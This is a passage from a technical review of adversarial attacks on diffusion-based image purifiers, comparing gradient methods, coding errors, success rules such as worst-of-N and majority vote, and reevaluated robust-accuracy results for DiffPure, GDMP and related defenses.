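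The last of these errors was in the code of DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on diffusion purifiers. Its gradient calculation was meant to follow the surrogate process, which uses the same large steps in both directions. According to Kassis and colleagues, the code instead ran the purifier forward with small steps, stored the resulting images, and then backpropagated through large steps starting from them. A large step from one stored image does not lead to the next image the code uses, so the result is not the gradient of either the small-step or the large-step chain.

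DiffHammer's settings used backward steps twice the size of the forward ones, and the resulting gradient differed from a correct surrogate's by about 100 percent. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, since the two chains have different numbers of steps and so need different noise draws. Kassis and colleagues do not say whether they matched the draws.

### Coding errors that affect only guided purifiers

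Checkpointing code that does not save its random draws reruns each step with new noise. This is harmless for plain DiffPure, because each step's derivative does not depend on the noise and the next rerun starts from a stored image that contains the original noise.

Guided purifiers can be different, because the guidance may use random numbers too. GDMP's guidance, for example, uses a noisy copy of the input. With mean squared error, the guidance is a simple subtraction and the noise still drops out of the derivative, at least when the model's variance is fixed. With SSIM, the derivative depends on the noisy copy, so new noise gives a different gradient. DiffGrad stores a random seed so it can reproduce every random draw.

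Missing guidance gradients are a more serious error. In plain DiffPure, the input affects the result only through the first noisy image. In a guided purifier it enters again at every step, as the picture the guidance pulls towards. Writing x for the input, the full gradient for one round of purification is

∇L(x) = √α(t*) · u₀ + Σₖ ( ∂Gₖ/∂x )ᵀ uₖ₊₁

where u₀ is the gradient with respect to the first noisy image. Basic checkpointing computes only the first term. Adding the sum is not enough either, because the guidance is already a gradient, that of the distance between two images. Differentiating it requires second derivatives, and automatic differentiation software discards the information needed for these unless the programmer asks it to keep it. The first term is then wrong too, since the guidance also depends on the image being cleaned.

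On one image purified with GDMP, leaving out these contributions produced a relative error of more than 10,000. The incomplete gradient was therefore about 10,000 times as long as the full one, and the missing contributions would have canceled nearly all of it. Kassis and colleagues call the incomplete gradient essentially meaningless for an attack.

That description of earlier attacks is too strong. Lee and Kim had already reduced GDMP's robust accuracy to about 24 percent using gradients that, according to Kassis and colleagues, lacked the guidance contributions. Under a comparable test, DiffGrad lowered it by a further five percentage points. The earlier gradients must therefore have contained much useful information, whatever their magnitude.

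Omitting guidance gradients should matter most for MimicDiffusion, whose output depends on the input only through guidance, so without them an attacker has no gradient at all. Kassis and colleagues report that DiffGrad broke this defense, and they credit the second derivatives. Even if the attack worked, that explanation is incomplete, because second derivatives alone should not get a gradient past the sign function in MimicDiffusion's guidance.

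### Checking a gradient before trusting it

Kassis and colleagues checked DiffGrad by comparing every recomputed image with the one stored on the forward pass, and found that they matched exactly. This check would catch mismatched times, new noise and the wrong step size, but not missing guidance gradients, because code can reproduce every image and still leave out one of the routes by which the input affects the loss. For the guidance gradients, they rely on the derivation.

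Two further checks cover that gap. An evaluator can shorten the chain until ordinary backpropagation fits in memory, then compare the two gradients, provided the ordinary version also keeps second derivatives. They can also slightly change the input of the full purifier and compare the resulting change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient, the same test that reveals rounded or erratic gradients. This second check needs no other gradient code, so it can expose a mistake that two implementations share.

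The practical effect of the errors is easier to judge from attack results than from gradient lengths. Kassis and colleagues repeated a full-gradient attack by Liu and colleagues on DiffPure, using DiffGrad and ten draws per gradient, and found robust accuracy 25 percentage points lower than originally reported. The comparison does not separate the effects of the individual errors. Replacing correct checkpointing with a correct surrogate had a much smaller effect, weakening the attack by about four percentage points (11 of 256 images) when the defense took a majority vote over ten purifications. A correctly implemented approximate method may therefore serve an attacker better than an exact method with coding errors.

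### Exactness, memory and time

The table compares the methods for a purifier with N steps and, for methods that use one, a surrogate with M steps. A forward pass is one evaluation of the score network, and a backward pass is one backpropagation through it. The counts are for a single random draw, so an attacker who averages over several draws has to multiply them by the number of draws.

| Method | Exactness | Memory | Time per gradient |
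|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | Exact for the chain the defender runs | Grows with N | N forward and N backward passes |
| Adjoint method | Exact only as the step size approaches zero | Constant | 2N forward and N backward passes |
| Surrogate process | Exact for the shorter chain, approximate for the real one | Grows with M | M forward and M backward passes |
| Checkpointing | Exact for the chain the defender runs, if every step is reproduced and every route from the input is included | One step's values plus N stored images | 2N forward and N backward passes |

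## When an attack on a randomized purifier counts as a success

Even when an attacker has exact gradients, a diffusion purifier's randomness can lead the classifier to label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang and colleagues, who designed the DiffHammer attack, purified each attacked CIFAR-10 image ten times with DiffPure, and the classifier gave 46.3 percent of the images a mix of right and wrong labels. The share was at least 32.6 percent for each of the three purifiers they tested. Measuring robust accuracy therefore requires a rule for deciding whether an attack with mixed results succeeded.

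### Four rules applied to one image

Let q be the chance that a single purification of a given image leads to a wrong label. Evaluators have used four rules:

- **Single test.** Purify the final adversarial image once. It survives with probability 1 − q.
- **Average over runs.** Purify it N times and score it by the share of runs that give the right label. The expected score is also 1 − q, but with less random error.
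- **Worst-of-N.** Purify it N times and count it as broken if any run gives a wrong label. It survives with probability (1 − q)ᴺ.
- **Majority vote.** Purify it N times and count it as broken if the most common label is wrong.

Suppose that q is 10 percent. The image survives a single test 90 percent of the time and ten tests about 35 percent of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A majority vote of ten runs can fail only if at least five are wrong. That happens about once in 600 votes, even if all the wrong runs agree on one label and ties count against the defender. The table applies the same assumptions to other values of q:

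| Runs with a wrong label | Survives one test | Survives ten tests | Survives a vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% | 63% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 17% |

Voting helps the defender only while the right label is the more common one across runs. If the chance q that a single run misclassifies the image is 60 percent, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single run. For an even chance of success, the attacker has to raise q to only about 7 percent under worst-of-ten, where one error in ten runs counts as a success, but to nearly 50 percent against a vote.

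Average accuracy doesn't show how errors are spread across images and runs. Suppose purifier A gets each image wrong on 10 percent of runs, independently, while purifier B gets the same 10 percent of images wrong on every run. Both have an average accuracy of 90 percent, but worst-of-ten accuracy is 35 percent for A and 90 percent for B.

### The average classifier

Hill and colleagues define their classifier by its average output scores over all runs, so they treat an occasional wrong run as a sampling error, not a successful attack. They found many images whose label varied when they averaged about 10 runs but was consistently right with about 150. Their attack therefore used 15 runs at each step to find candidate successes, and they checked each one with 150 runs before counting it.

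Averaging the scores across runs is closer to taking a majority vote than to measuring average accuracy, which counts right and wrong runs. Unlike in a vote, however, a few runs with large margins can outweigh many with small ones. If the right label leads by 1 point on nine runs and trails by 20 points on the tenth, the averaged scores give the wrong label, although a vote would give the right one by nine to one.

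The argument is sound for a system that averages 150 runs, but DiffPure normally purifies each image once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, contrast this with randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Repeated sampling makes that label nearly deterministic, whereas a diffusion purifier's label comes from a single draw. An attack on DiffPure can therefore succeed when that one draw gives the wrong label, even if the average over many draws would have been right.

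### Attackers who can try again

Unlike a deterministic defense, a randomized one can give a different answer each time it receives the same image, so an attacker who fails once may submit the image again. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't have to improve the image between attempts and needs to see only the resulting label.

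Wang and colleagues apply this argument to diffusion purifiers. Their example is a login, where an attacker needs to succeed only once to get in. They found that testing each image once overstated DiffPure's robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points.

They recommend running at least as many tests as the attacker will have attempts. For a face-recognition login that allows five attempts, the relevant measure is worst-of-five accuracy. An image with q = 10 percent survives all five attempts 59 percent of the time, but a single test would find no failure 90 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that fewer than five tests per image cannot give an unbiased estimate of the probability of surviving all five attempts. With ten tests and one failure, the unbiased estimate is 50 percent, because half of the ways to choose five of the ten runs leave out the failure.

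The login example fits their experiments imperfectly, because they count any wrong label as a success. An impostor at a login needs the system to accept them as one particular person, and most wrong labels would get them rejected. A spam filter is a better match, since the only wrong label for a spam message is "not spam", which gets it delivered.

Kassis and colleagues point out that filters for spam, phishing and child sexual abuse material often keep no record of earlier submissions, so an attacker can retry without limit. In that case, no fixed N is large enough. An image with q = 1 percent gets through after 100 attempts on average, and the chance that it is blocked 500 times in a row is less than 1 percent. The filter is safe only if q is practically zero for every image the attacker can make.

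Lucas and colleagues suggest fixing the random seed so that the defense uses the same noise every time and the attacker gains nothing by retrying. If a tenth of possible seeds lead to a wrong label for an image, a randomly chosen fixed seed has a 90 percent chance of leading to the right one, however often the attacker resubmits the image. However, the attacker may discover the fixed noise and exploit it. Deriving a different seed from each image would make the noise harder to target, but the attacker could then get new noise by changing one pixel.

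### Single tests and majority votes

One run cannot determine an image's chance of misclassification, which is why Kassis and colleagues call the single test "statistically invalid". But testing many images once each gives an unbiased estimate of average accuracy, with a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points for 512 images. This average is the right measure for an attacker who submits each image once, such as a spammer who sends many different messages and cares only about the share that gets through. The single test is misleading as evidence about an attacker who can retry.

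Kassis and colleagues also reject the average over runs. Their stronger objection is that it doesn't distinguish occasional errors on many images from constant errors on a few, as with purifiers A and B. They also argue that a few fragile images can dominate the average, but each image has equal weight, so in a test of 256 images, one image can change it by at most 0.4 percentage points.

They propose changing the defense itself so that it purifies each image several times and returns the most common label. This is a fairer test of what purification can achieve, because an attack has to make wrong labels common instead of succeeding on one bad draw. For the same set of runs, majority-vote accuracy cannot be lower than worst-of-N accuracy, because a label that is right on every run also wins the vote.

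However, a majority-vote result doesn't apply to a system that purifies only once. Voting also takes more computation, about ten times as much for ten purifications as for one. Wang and colleagues add that voting makes a randomized defense behave more like a deterministic one, which may remove some of the benefit of randomness.

Voting also doesn't stop retries from working, because each vote uses new random draws. With q = 10 percent and ten runs per vote, an image is labeled correctly in all 1,000 attempts only about 19 percent of the time, if ties count as failures. With 150 runs per vote, that image would almost never be mislabeled, but no practical number of runs makes the result reliable when q is very close to 50 percent. Lucas and colleagues observed the effect of retries on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images defended by randomized smoothing. Even with votes over 100 noisy copies, the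 share of images labeled correctly every time fell as the number of attempts increased.

The vote also has to cover all the randomness in the defense. Wang and colleagues tested DiffSmooth, which purifies an image once and then takes a vote over noisy copies of the result. In one of their two settings, its accuracy on clean images averaged 84.63 percent, but its worst-of-ten accuracy was 74.02 percent. If the single purification turns a cat into something like a dog, a vote over copies of that image is unlikely to correct the error.

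### Worst-of-N accuracy without an attack

Worst-of-N accuracy can only stay the same or fall as an evaluator adds runs, even if no one has attacked the images. Wang and colleagues measured it on clean images from three datasets, including ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes:

| Dataset | Purifier | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, worst-of-ten |
|---|---|---|---|
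| CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | GDMP | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | DiffPure | 53.18% | 26.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | GDMP | 64.20% | 40.23% |
| ImageNette | DiffPure | 97.03% | 95.31% |
| ImageNette | GDMP | 97.11% | 94.53% |

If DiffPure's errors on CIFAR-10 were spread evenly over the images, its worst-of-ten accuracy would be about 39 percent. The measured accuracy is 76.56 percent, so a minority of difficult images account for most of the errors. On CIFAR-100, almost three quarters of the clean images received a wrong label at least once in ten runs.

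A worst-of-ten result under attack therefore has to be compared with worst-of-ten accuracy on clean images. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, comparing it with average clean accuracy would attribute to the attack a 14-point drop that occurs without any attack. Kassis and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 89.06 percent beside their worst-of-ten results for DiffPure. That figure probably comes from a single run per image, since it is close to the average in the table and far above the worst-of-ten figure. If so, their comparison makes the attack look more damaging than it was.

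### Lucky images during the attack

An attack produces many candidate images, and luck can affect which one the evaluator keeps. Liu and colleagues found this problem in AutoAttack's code, which accepted an image as adversarial if it was misclassified in a single run, and so kept images that had succeeded by chance and often failed when tested again. When they instead chose the candidate with the lowest accuracy over 20 runs, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 62.11 to 56.25 percent, almost the same as under PGD with EOT. This may explain much of AutoAttack's earlier weakness against diffusion purifiers.

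Reporting a lucky attack result without retesting the image makes the purifier look less robust than it is. Wang and colleagues run ten purifications at each step of their attack and report the lowest robustness found at any step. They argue that this leaks no information because each step uses new random draws. That is true of any one step, but choosing the lowest result favors steps with draws that happened to help the attack.

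The attack can run for up to 150 steps with ten purifier runs at each, which gives 1,500 chances for a wrong label. If an image has q = 0.1 percent and the attack never raises it, at least one of those runs will still be wrong about 78 percent of the time. Worst-of-ten would then count the attack as a success, although resubmitting any of its images ten times would succeed only about 1 percent of the time. The worst-of-ten figures of Kassis and colleagues have the same weakness, because their attack also tests each step and stops at the first success.

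An evaluator can correct for this by choosing the final image first and then testing it with new random draws. If the attacker submits every candidate to the live system, the evaluator should report the total number of submissions as N and test the clean images the same number of times.

Different rules can also make one attack look better than another. Kassis and colleagues repeated the attack of Liu and colleagues on DiffPure, found robust accuracy 25 points lower, and credited their own more accurate gradients. But they say Liu and colleagues' rule counted an image as broken if any of 20 purifications failed, while Liu and colleagues say they used the 20 runs to choose the image with the lowest accuracy. If the two groups did score their results differently, counting any failure as a break could account for much of the gap.

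## How far the measured robustness of diffusion purifiers fell

When Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure in 2022, they reported 70.64 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In some later evaluations of the same purifier, at the same perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was below 20 percent. Better gradients explain only part of this fall, because researchers also changed the attack, the number of test images, the rule for counting a success and sometimes the classifier. Some of these figures therefore can't be compared directly.

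The table gives the main results for DiffPure and for GDMP, which pulls the purified image towards its input. WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are two sizes of the WideResNet classifier, and the second is much larger. Every attack listed averaged its gradients over 10 to 128 random draws per step.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Images | Attack | Gradient | Success rule | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
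| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 512 | AutoAttack | Adjoint | Single test | 70.64% | – |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | 512 | AutoAttack | Surrogate | Single test | 63.60% | – |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | 512 | PGD | Surrogate | Single test | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-70-16 | 512 | PGD | Surrogate | Single test | 51.13% | – |
| *ADBM* | WRN-70-16 | 512 | PGD | Checkpointing | Single test | 45.83% | 22.07% |
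| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 512 | PGD | Mismatched surrogate | Average of ten | 52.73% | 49.41% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 512 | PGD | Mismatched surrogate | Worst-of-ten | 31.05% | 36.91% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 512 | DiffHammer | Mismatched surrogate | Worst-of-ten | 22.66% | 27.54% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 256 | AutoAttack | Checkpointing | Single test | 48.05% | 19.53% |
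| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 256 | AutoAttack | Checkpointing | Worst-of-ten | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 256 | AutoAttack | Checkpointing | Majority of ten | 39.45% | 16.80% |

### A better gradient and a different attack

Lee and Kim stayed close to the original test, using the same classifier architecture and number of images, and reported the mean of five runs. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged over 20 purifications at each step. Robust accuracy was 74.38 percent with adjoint gradients, as in the DiffPure paper, and 46.84 percent with gradients from a 20-step surrogate process. The attack and the success rule were the same both times, so the gradient alone accounts for the fall of 27.5 points.

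They also ran AutoAttack with surrogate gradients. Together with Nie and colleagues' own result, that gives all four combinations for DiffPure:

| Attack | Adjoint gradients | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | 74.38% | 46.84% |

PGD was the weaker attack with adjoint gradients but much the stronger one with surrogate gradients. Switching to both PGD and surrogate gradients lowered DiffPure's published accuracy by 24 points. Switching only the gradients would have lowered it by seven points, and switching only the attack would have raised it by almost four.

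AutoAttack was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it ran for 100 steps instead of 200. It also probably kept images that had fooled the classifier by chance, a fault Liu and colleagues later found in its code. The gap between the attacks was much smaller under an L2 limit of 0.5, which restricts the overall length of the perturbation. Under that limit, accuracy was 79.45 percent against PGD and 81.70 percent against AutoAttack.

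GDMP fell further because its designers had relied on BPDA. When Lee and Kim repeated the BPDA test on GDMP with guidance based on mean squared error, robust accuracy was 75.59 percent, and PGD with surrogate gradients cut it to 24.06 percent. The same PGD attack left 38.44 percent without guidance and 6.88 percent with SSIM guidance. ADP, the Langevin purifier, fell from 66.91 to 33.48 percent, and DISCO fell from 47.18 percent to zero.

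By these measurements, DiffPure was no longer more robust than adversarially trained models. In Lee and Kim's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained WRN-28-10 kept 66.01 percent accuracy under PGD, 19 points more than DiffPure. On ImageNet, at 4/255 with a ResNet-50 classifier, the two approaches were about level, at 38.71 percent for DiffPure and 39.11 percent for the best adversarially trained model. But the ImageNet attack on DiffPure used only 20 PGD steps, and memory limited its surrogate to ten function calls, so 38.71 percent is a looser upper estimate of DiffPure's robustness than the CIFAR-10 figure.

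Lee and Kim also contradicted the DiffPure paper's finding that purification makes an adversarially trained classifier more robust. One such classifier had 69.03 percent robust accuracy on its own, 58.24 percent behind a diffusion purifier with DiffPure's usual amount of noise, and 52.97 percent with twice as many noising steps. Wang and colleagues, who designed the DiffHammer attack, found a similar drop, from 60.0 percent to an average of about 52 percent, when they put DiffPure in front of their most robust classifier. A likely reason is that adversarial training prepares a classifier for small, bounded changes, and a purifier makes larger ones.

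### Exact gradients in *ADBM*

*ADBM* replaced the surrogate process with checkpointing and otherwise used nearly the same PGD attack as Lee and Kim, again on 512 images. DiffPure's robust accuracy under this attack was 45.83 percent.

This is one point below the earlier 46.84 percent, but the two figures are for different classifiers. On the larger WRN-70-16, which *ADBM* used, the surrogate attack had left robust accuracy at 51.13 percent, so exact gradients lowered it by about five points. Doubling the number of draws then gave 45.64 percent, and doubling the number of steps gave 46.16 percent. These differences are well within the variation between runs, so more computation of the same kind would probably not have helped the attacker, though a different kind of attack still might.

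*ADBM* applied its attack to other purifiers too, including several that were meant to improve on DiffPure:

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, five DDIM steps | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| DiffPure with Langevin updates | 92.18% | 43.75% |
| GDMP | 93.16% | 22.07% |
| ScoreOpt, which optimizes the image under a diffusion model | 91.41% | 13.28% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% |

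Guidance and score optimization made purification much less robust than plain DiffPure, and Langevin updates barely changed robustness. ADBM is the paper's own purifier, a diffusion model fine-tuned to turn noised adversarial images back into clean ones. Its 5.5-point lead over DiffPure is plausible, since both faced the same attack, but each figure varied by about two points between runs.

Under the L-infinity limit, the best adversarially trained classifier in this comparison kept 70.72 percent accuracy. The order reversed at an L2 limit of 1, a kind of perturbation the classifier had not been trained against. There it kept 28.98 percent, compared with 60.8 percent for DiffPure and 63.3 percent for ADBM. The reevaluations therefore overturned DiffPure's advantage on the standard benchmark, but not its advantage against perturbations outside the classifier's training.

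### Average and worst-of-ten results from one attack

Wang and colleagues purified each image ten times at every step, so they could report both average and worst-of-ten accuracy for the same attack. The difference between the two is the clearest measure of how much the success rule matters. Under PGD, DiffPure's accuracy was 52.73 percent on average and 31.05 percent in the worst of ten, a difference of almost 22 points. For GDMP the difference was 12.5 points.

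The effect was smaller on ImageNette, a subset of ten easy ImageNet classes. Under the DiffHammer attack at 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 38.36 percent on average and 31.25 percent under worst-of-ten, a gap of only seven points. Most images were either misclassified on nearly every run or correctly classified on all ten.

DiffPure's average of 52.73 percent is seven points above the earlier single-test result in *ADBM* for the same size of classifier, and GDMP's average of 49.41 percent is 27 points above its *ADBM* result. Wang and colleagues' PGD attack was evidently weak, even though they applied a stricter success rule than the earlier evaluations in the table. The mismatched step sizes that Kassis and colleagues found in the DiffHammer code are a likely cause, though differences in how the two groups set up GDMP could also have contributed.

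The DiffHammer attack, which weights gradients from some purification runs more heavily than others, did better than PGD. It lowered worst-of-ten accuracy to 22.66 percent for DiffPure and 27.54 percent for GDMP. A third purifier, LM, adjusts the image until a diffusion model can denoise it with little error. Its average accuracy fell from 87.77 percent on clean images to 16.15 percent under attack, and its worst-of-ten accuracy fell to 8.01 percent.

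### DiffBreak's results

Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with DiffGrad, their corrected gradient code, for up to 100 steps on 256 CIFAR-10 images. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19 percent under worst-of-ten scoring and 39.45 percent when a majority vote over ten purifications decided the label. GDMP's was 7.03 and 16.80 percent, respectively. On clean images, majority-vote accuracy was 91.02 percent with DiffPure and 92.19 percent with GDMP.

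The majority-vote results are stronger evidence against purification, because occasional unlucky runs cannot explain them. The attack changed DiffPure's majority vote from correct to wrong on about half of all test images.

Kassis and colleagues swapped two figures when comparing their results with those of Wang and colleagues. They give 36.91 percent for PGD on DiffPure and 31.05 percent for PGD on GDMP, but the original table has them the other way round. With the figures corrected, worst-of-ten accuracy fell by 14 points for DiffPure, not 20, and by 30 points for GDMP, not 24. The larger drop for GDMP makes sense because DiffGrad also corrects the guidance gradients, which plain DiffPure does not have.

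Purifying each image more times helped the defender only if the system took a majority vote. With 128 purifications, majority-vote accuracy rose to about 48 percent for DiffPure and 33 percent for GDMP, even though the attacker also averaged 128 draws. Worst-of-128 accuracy for DiffPure was 17.58 percent, almost the same as its worst-of-ten accuracy. An image with a 1 percent chance of misclassification per run would fail at least once in 128 runs about 72 percent of the time, so most of the images that survived all 128 probably had a much smaller chance.

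On ImageNet, Kassis and colleagues used a limit of 4/255 and eight purifications per image. DeiT-S in the table is a transformer, unlike the WideResNets.

| Purifier and classifier | Clean accuracy, majority | Worst-of-eight | Majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DiffPure, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| GDMP, DeiT-S | 75.0% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

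GDMP was no worse than DiffPure on ImageNet, although it had been far worse on CIFAR-10. It used four rounds of purification with mean squared error on CIFAR-10 but one round with SSIM on ImageNet, so its results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on the other. All three majority-vote results are below the 38.71 percent that Lee and Kim measured for DiffPure with ResNet-50, but the classifiers differ, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from the attack.

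### Why the single-test figure is no lower than before

To isolate the effect of their gradients, Kassis and colleagues also tested DiffPure with one purification per image, as earlier work had done. They measured a robustness of 48.05 percent and call this a slight improvement on the surrogate attack, for which they list 48.28 percent. But Lee and Kim reported a mean of 46.84 percent for that attack, with a standard deviation of 1.44 points. The two add up to exactly 48.28, so the comparison apparently used the upper end of the range instead of the mean. Their GDMP figure, 24.53 percent, is likewise the mean of 24.06 plus the standard deviation of 0.47.

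The attack with exact gradients was 1.2 points weaker than the mean on DiffPure and 4.5 points stronger than the mean on GDMP. With 256 test images, the standard error at this accuracy is about three points, so the DiffPure result gives no reason to prefer either method.

The attacks also differed. The 46.84 percent came from 200 steps of PGD, whereas Kassis and colleagues used ten steps of AutoAttack, though with 128 draws per step instead of 20. A fairer comparison is with earlier AutoAttack results on the same size of classifier, which were 63.60 percent with surrogate gradients and 62.11 percent in Liu and colleagues' evaluation with checkpointing. DiffGrad's result is at least 14 points lower than both. DiffGrad made AutoAttack much stronger, but only to about the level that PGD had reached in 2023 and that DiffAttack had reached with 46.88 percent.

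Two other experiments are better evidence that exact gradients beat surrogate ones on DiffPure. Using exact gradients, *ADBM* reported robustness about five points lower than the surrogate result for the same size of classifier. In Kassis and colleagues' own majority-vote test, exact gradients had a similar advantage of about four points.

### The collapse of MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion, which uses the input only for guidance, had the highest reported robustness of these purifiers, above 92 percent under AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues suspected that the original attack had lost the guidance gradients, so they attacked MimicDiffusion again with DiffGrad, using 128 draws for each gradient and 128 purifications for each evaluation.

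| Classifier | Original result | Majority of 128 | Worst-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 92.67% | 25.78% | 2.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 92.26% | 27.73% | 4.3% |

The stricter worst-of-128 rule does not explain most of this drop, since accuracy with WRN-28-10 fell by 67 points even under the majority vote. The stricter rule lowered it by another 23 points, to 2.73 percent, but that figure is a poor guide to accuracy against an attacker who submits an image once.

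Kassis and colleagues do not explain how the new gradients got past the sign function in MimicDiffusion's guidance. That doesn't invalidate the result, since they confirm each adversarial image by running the purifier forward. A greater concern is that their version of MimicDiffusion may differ from the original. They give no clean accuracy alongside these results, so their version may already have performed worse without an attack, though it would have to perform very badly to account for a fall of this size.

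### Separating gradients from the success rule

DiffPure's robust accuracy with the larger classifier was originally reported as 71.29 percent. The surrogate gradients and the switch to PGD lowered it to 51.13 percent, and exact gradients lowered it to 45.83 percent. All three figures used a single test, while worst-of-ten accuracy was 17.19 percent. Better attacks therefore account for roughly 25 points of the total fall, and the change from a single test to worst-of-ten accounts for roughly 29.

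The worst-of-ten rule probably explains most of that last drop. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, switching from the average to worst-of-ten lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 20 to 22 points with the attack unchanged. The other seven or so points could come from DiffGrad's corrections, from a different set of images, or from counting lucky successes during the attack. The rule also lowers DiffPure's accuracy on clean images by 14 points, so some of its effect is unrelated to the attack.

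For GDMP, switching to exact gradients mattered far more than switching to worst-of-ten testing. Robust accuracy under a single test fell 56 points, from 75.59 percent with BPDA to 19.53 percent with exact gradients. It fell only another 12.5 points, to 7.03 percent, under worst-of-ten testing, even though the classifier also changed.

No division of this kind is exact, because the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already happened. Kassis and colleagues tested both kinds of gradient under both of their rules:

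| Purifier | Gradient | Majority of ten | Worst-of-ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 72.27% | 32.81% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 39.45% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 53.52% | 27.73% |
| GDMP | Exact | 16.80% | 7.03% |

For DiffPure, replacing BPDA with exact gradients lowered accuracy by 33 points under the majority vote but by only 16 under worst-of-ten. Many images already failed occasionally under BPDA, and one failure is enough to break an image under worst-of-ten, so exact gradients had fewer left to break. The total fall of 55 points can therefore be attributed mostly to the gradients or mostly to the evaluation rule, depending on which is changed first. The majority-vote column is the better guide to what the gradients contributed because luck affects it least. In that column, exact gradients lowered GDMP's accuracy by 37 points.

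### How designers tested newer purifiers

Some later papers tested their purifiers against much stronger attacks from the start. *NADD*, from January 2026, adds far more noise than DiffPure. To keep the content of the image, it pulls the early denoising steps towards a target that lies a short random distance from the input. The pull is a simple difference between two images, so differentiating it requires no second derivatives, whereas differentiating GDMP's guidance does. This and the short purification chain make full gradients practical. The paper's PGD attack averages 20 draws per step and takes 200 steps on CIFAR-10, but only 20 steps on ImageNet.

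*NADD* reports 44.23 percent robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, and calls this a record, 2.07 points above the previous best. The previous best appears to be the 42.15 percent that Lee and Kim measured for their own purifier, using PGD with surrogate gradients. *NADD* took its baseline figures from the original papers instead of rerunning the attacks. AutoAttack usually gives diffusion purifiers higher robust accuracy than PGD does, which would favor the newer purifier, but exact gradients would lower its score. A two-point lead is too small to show which purifier is more robust.

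*NADD* conjectures that adding noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks" that depend on estimates from the diffusion model, which also needs further testing. If the noise helped by making those estimates unreliable, the adversarial examples would still exist, and this would be gradient masking, which the paper says it does not rely on. An evaluator could check by using many more than 20 draws per step. If robust accuracy kept falling as the number of draws increased, noise in the gradients had been protecting the purifier. In *ADBM*, going from 20 to 40 draws made no difference for DiffPure, but a purifier that adds more noise may need more draws.

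Among other recent papers, *AMRM-Pure* also uses AutoAttack with full gradients, while *PurSAMERE* still relies on BPDA. Full gradients make a collapse like GDMP's less likely, but it is still necessary to choose a strong attack and to purify each image more than once.

None of the reevaluations in the main table covered *NADD* or *AMRM-Pure*, so the only evidence for the record of 44.23 percent is the designers' own attack. Other researchers have attacked sample-specific noise injection, the 2025 method that sets the noise level separately for each image. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, BPDA images fooled the classifier about four times as often behind this purifier as behind DiffPure, the method it was meant to improve. The researchers had made those images to attack a different purifier, so an attack designed for sample-specific noise injection could fool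 the classifier even more often.

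## Attack objectives aimed at the purification process

Most of the attacks that lowered these scores try only to raise the classifier's loss, using gradients passed back through the purifier. Some researchers doubted that those gradients would remain usable, so they designed attacks that also target the images the purifier produces or choose among its random runs. These attacks lowered the measured robustness of diffusion purifiers, but they usually changed the gradient calculation or the search method as well, and only later tests showed that the new objectives had contributed little.

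### Output objectives and intermediate objectives

An objective on the classifier's output measures the attacker's goal, a wrong label, but its gradient has to pass back through the classifier and every purification step. An objective on the purifier's intermediate images can be computed partway along the chain, so its gradient passes through fewer steps. However, this second objective contains no information about labels, so an attack could change the intermediate images greatly and still produce a final image that the classifier labels correctly.

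Kang and colleagues, who designed DiffAttack, considered keeping the label by running a classifier on the intermediate images. They chose an objective that needs no classifier because an ordinary one gives poor gradients on such noisy images, and training a separate one for each noise level would have taken too much computation.

### DiffAttack's added loss

A diffusion purifier passes through each noise level twice, once while adding noise and once while removing it. Let xₜ be the image at level t on the way up and xₜ′ the image at the same level on the way down. The deviated-reconstruction loss is the average distance between them:

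L_dev = E[ w(t) · d(xₜ, xₜ′) ]

Here d is a distance, w(t) is a weight for each level, and the average covers a random sample of levels and several purification runs. In the experiments every sampled level had the same weight. The attack maximizes

L = L_cls + λ · L_dev

where L_cls is an ordinary classification loss and λ sets the balance. Kang and colleagues used λ = 1.

They argue that pushing the two images apart makes the score network's estimates inaccurate, and they support this with a theorem about D, the total variation distance between the distributions of xₜ and xₜ′ for an adversarial input:

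D ≤ ½ √(S + C₁) + √(2 − 2 exp(−C₂‖δ‖²)) + e

S is the average squared difference between the score network's output and the true score of the images the purifier produces. δ is the perturbation, e is the purifier's reconstruction error on clean images, C₁ is a positive constant, and C₂ = 1/(8(1 − α(t))). The idea is that a large D forces S to be large.

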